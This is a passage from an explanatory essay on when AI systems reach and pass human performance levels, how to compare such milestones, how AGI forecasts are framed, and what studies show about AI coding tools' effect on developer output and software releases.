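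The trained human at the other end of the range was a single annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. In *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, Karlsson objects that much of the difficulty came from fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. People could see that a picture showed a dog, while a system might name the breed correctly or mistake the dog for a rug. He cites a later study that allowed several labels per image and separated living things from objects. In that study, the median person scored 99% and the best model scored 95%. On that evidence, systems had not crossed the whole range by 2015.

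Other cases fall in between. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took about twenty years to cross the human range in the video game StarCraft, although it reached only a high professional level, not a superhuman one. In the quiz show Jeopardy, systems took only two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to beating the best players, according to *The range of human intelligence*, but AI Impacts suspects that the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

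### Whether the range is wide or narrow

People disagree about what these durations imply. Some argue that human brains are so alike that getting from a mediocre person's level to a genius's should take little engineering effort. AI Impacts replies that differences between people are weak evidence of how much engineering effort is needed. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as a mediocre runner.

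*The Problem*, an essay about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that systems in board games and protein structure prediction "spent little or no time" at the level of top professionals before vastly surpassing them. This needn't conflict with the table, because the essay's claim covers only the time spent near the top of the human range, while AI Impacts measures from the bottom. But the claim fits Go much better than chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, and nine years passed before any program's rating exceeded the best human's. In Go, the version of AlphaGo released five months after the program beat the top-ranked player won 89 of 100 games against its predecessor.

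Some programs have since learned chess and Go by playing against themselves, passing the best humans within hours or days. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion, notes that this doesn't show the range of human ability is narrow, since the first programs at a weak human level came decades earlier. Even so, it suggests that the self-play results may be more relevant to how quickly future systems cross the range. AI Impacts also concedes that most of its well-documented cases are board games, that general intelligence may behave differently, and that AI systems that improve themselves could cross the range much faster.

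### How much warning a beginner level gives

Four cases, with durations from three to 49 years, are too few for a confident prediction. Someone who expected decades of warning after a system reached beginner level would have been right about chess but badly wrong about image classification. On technical tests, AI went from the level of average people to that of domain experts in 29 months, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's dates. A government that needs three years to pass a law would have had too little time if it had waited for the first milestone before starting.

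Someone also has to notice that AI has passed human beginners for that milestone to give warning. For Go, Grace could say only that programs seem to have passed human beginners by 1987, though a more thorough search might narrow the date. A more recent system may pass beginners in a field before anyone collects a human baseline there, in which case some of the warning time is lost before the milestone is reported.

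There may be no single date when AI starts to have human-level general ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, and to make surprising errors even where it is strong. Similarly, Margondai and colleagues say that models have passed expert baselines on many bounded tasks, while people keep a decisive advantage in long-term reliability, truly new problems and learning from few examples. Such a system can be excellent at one part of a job and poor at another, so warning time makes more sense for a particular task than for "human-level AI".

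### Comparing two milestones

Two milestones are directly comparable if they use the same group of people, the same tasks, the same required reliability and the same conditions. If any of these differ, anyone comparing the milestones needs a conversion and should state it.

Suppose Company A's system outscores 90% of accounting graduates and Company B's outscores 75% of licensed accountants. If licensed accountants are the top half of graduates on the same test, A's system outscores 80% of them and ranks higher than B's, even though B's claim sounds more impressive because licensed accountants are a stronger group.

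Success rates are harder to convert when they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose A's system completes 80% of tasks at least once in four attempts, and B's completes 60% on a single attempt. If A's attempts are independent and the tasks are equally hard, its system succeeds on only 33% of single attempts. If the system always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its single-attempt rate is 80%. Readers need A's single-attempt results, which A presumably has, to tell which system is more reliable.

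If one milestone is based on a test of tax returns and another on a test of audits, the two scores alone can't show which is the greater achievement, but results from other systems tested on both might. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale connects tests in this way. This method fails when different things are hard for people and for models. The lab left out eight of 38 tests, many of them puzzles or common-sense questions that are easy for people but have been hard for models. When it put them back, the scale rated average people as more capable than domain experts, mainly because the two groups had taken different tests.

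The same gain in percentile can require different gains in ability, depending on where it starts. If ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.1, more than four times as much. A system that improved by a quarter of a standard deviation every year would take one year to make the first move and over four to make the second. Its progress would appear to stall near the top even though its rate of improvement hadn't changed.

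Named levels can be just as uneven. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, average people are at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. The first two steps are about the same size, and models took 14 and 15 months to climb them. The last step is twice as large. Extending the trend in a straight line, the lab forecasts that models will reach the level of top performers in October 2027. Treating the levels as equal steps would have given a date around August 2026.

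### Forecasts that use human levels

The lab's forecast has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but this leaves out the uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. Their position is based on two scores of 90%, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the other from the top player on a test called GeoBench. Scores from a few more top performers could move the forecast date considerably.

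The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a much later date for artificial general intelligence, 2050. The main reason for the difference may be the definition, which requires a system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The milestone is therefore reached only when systems pass that level in the last occupation. If they passed it in one occupation after another at a steady pace from 2027 to 2050, they would have done so in half of these occupations by the middle of 2038, but the milestone would still be 12 years away.

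The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Together, the two answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. A headline that left out the condition would overstate the experts' confidence.

AI Impacts has also surveyed machine-learning researchers about less demanding levels of competence. Its 2016 survey included forecasts of when AI would beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, and when it would translate about as well as an amateur who is fluent in both languages. The median forecast was 2024 for translation and 2026 for writing a good high-school history essay. Language models could arguably do both by 2023, but the survey had no fixed test or judge for such milestones, so two people can agree on what models can do and still disagree about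 whether a milestone has been reached.

A single condition can keep a milestone unmet for years. Survey respondents also estimated when a system would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player the following year, but it had played millions of games against itself, so its win didn't meet that condition.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows the clearest effect of wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone shouldn't come 69 years after the first. Both questions were about what would be possible, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. At least one date must be a poor guide to what the researchers would believe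 if they considered both questions together.

### Code written and software shipped

A milestone based on test scores is meant to indicate something else, such as more or better work. Software development is a good place to check whether it does, because developers leave detailed records of what they write and finish.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. The paper estimates what happened after developers adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished. The table shows the combined effect.

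| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Someone who judged the tools by lines of code would expect a far larger change than the useful improvement seen in releases.

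Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. People still have to review changes, combine them and decide when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how strong this effect is, suppose that the two count equally at one stage of the work:

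output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the amount of code coming in and *h* is the human effort at that stage, both starting at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows why a system could pass many coding milestones without much effect on finished software until it also takes over some of the reviewing.

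Finished software doesn't always get used either. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 on Apple's and Google's app stores and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four. The new applications may be worse, or users may need more time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, which may provide some of the benefits.

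### What the studies can attribute to AI

Developers who adopt AI tools may already be more active than others, which would exaggerate the tools' effect in a simple comparison. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer from one year earlier who had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. Using the earlier year avoids counting developers who use AI privately as non-users. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, and the researchers ran the same analysis on non-AI coding tools as a check.

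This is fairly convincing evidence that the tools increased coding activity, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the increase. A developer might adopt an agent because she is about to start a large project, which past activity wouldn't reveal, and other things could have changed between the two years.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a single company more closely in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper limit than to an average. They had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

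The company's output reached about double its earlier rate in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the goal was announced, but it rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with use. After strictly controlling for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the increase at the observed level of use was about 50%. So only part of the doubling can be confidently attributed to each developer's use of AI. The rest could include unrelated changes at the company, but it could also include benefits of AI that reached everyone at once.

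A public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. When He and colleagues checked for this, they found instead that the additional pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The downside was in review, where each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, although problems with code can take longer than a few months to emerge.

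Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers, so He and colleagues compared each developer with her own earlier record. This controls for stable differences between developers, but some may still have used AI most heavily in months when they had more work.

Neither study can show that reaching a human level caused the gains. The company's target came a month after models passed domain experts on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, but output grew over the following ten months as developers used the tools more. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of three successive generations of models, partly because the records don't show which model each developer used. A company could test this by keeping some randomly chosen teams on the older model for a few months after a new one came out and comparing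 how much finished software each group delivered.
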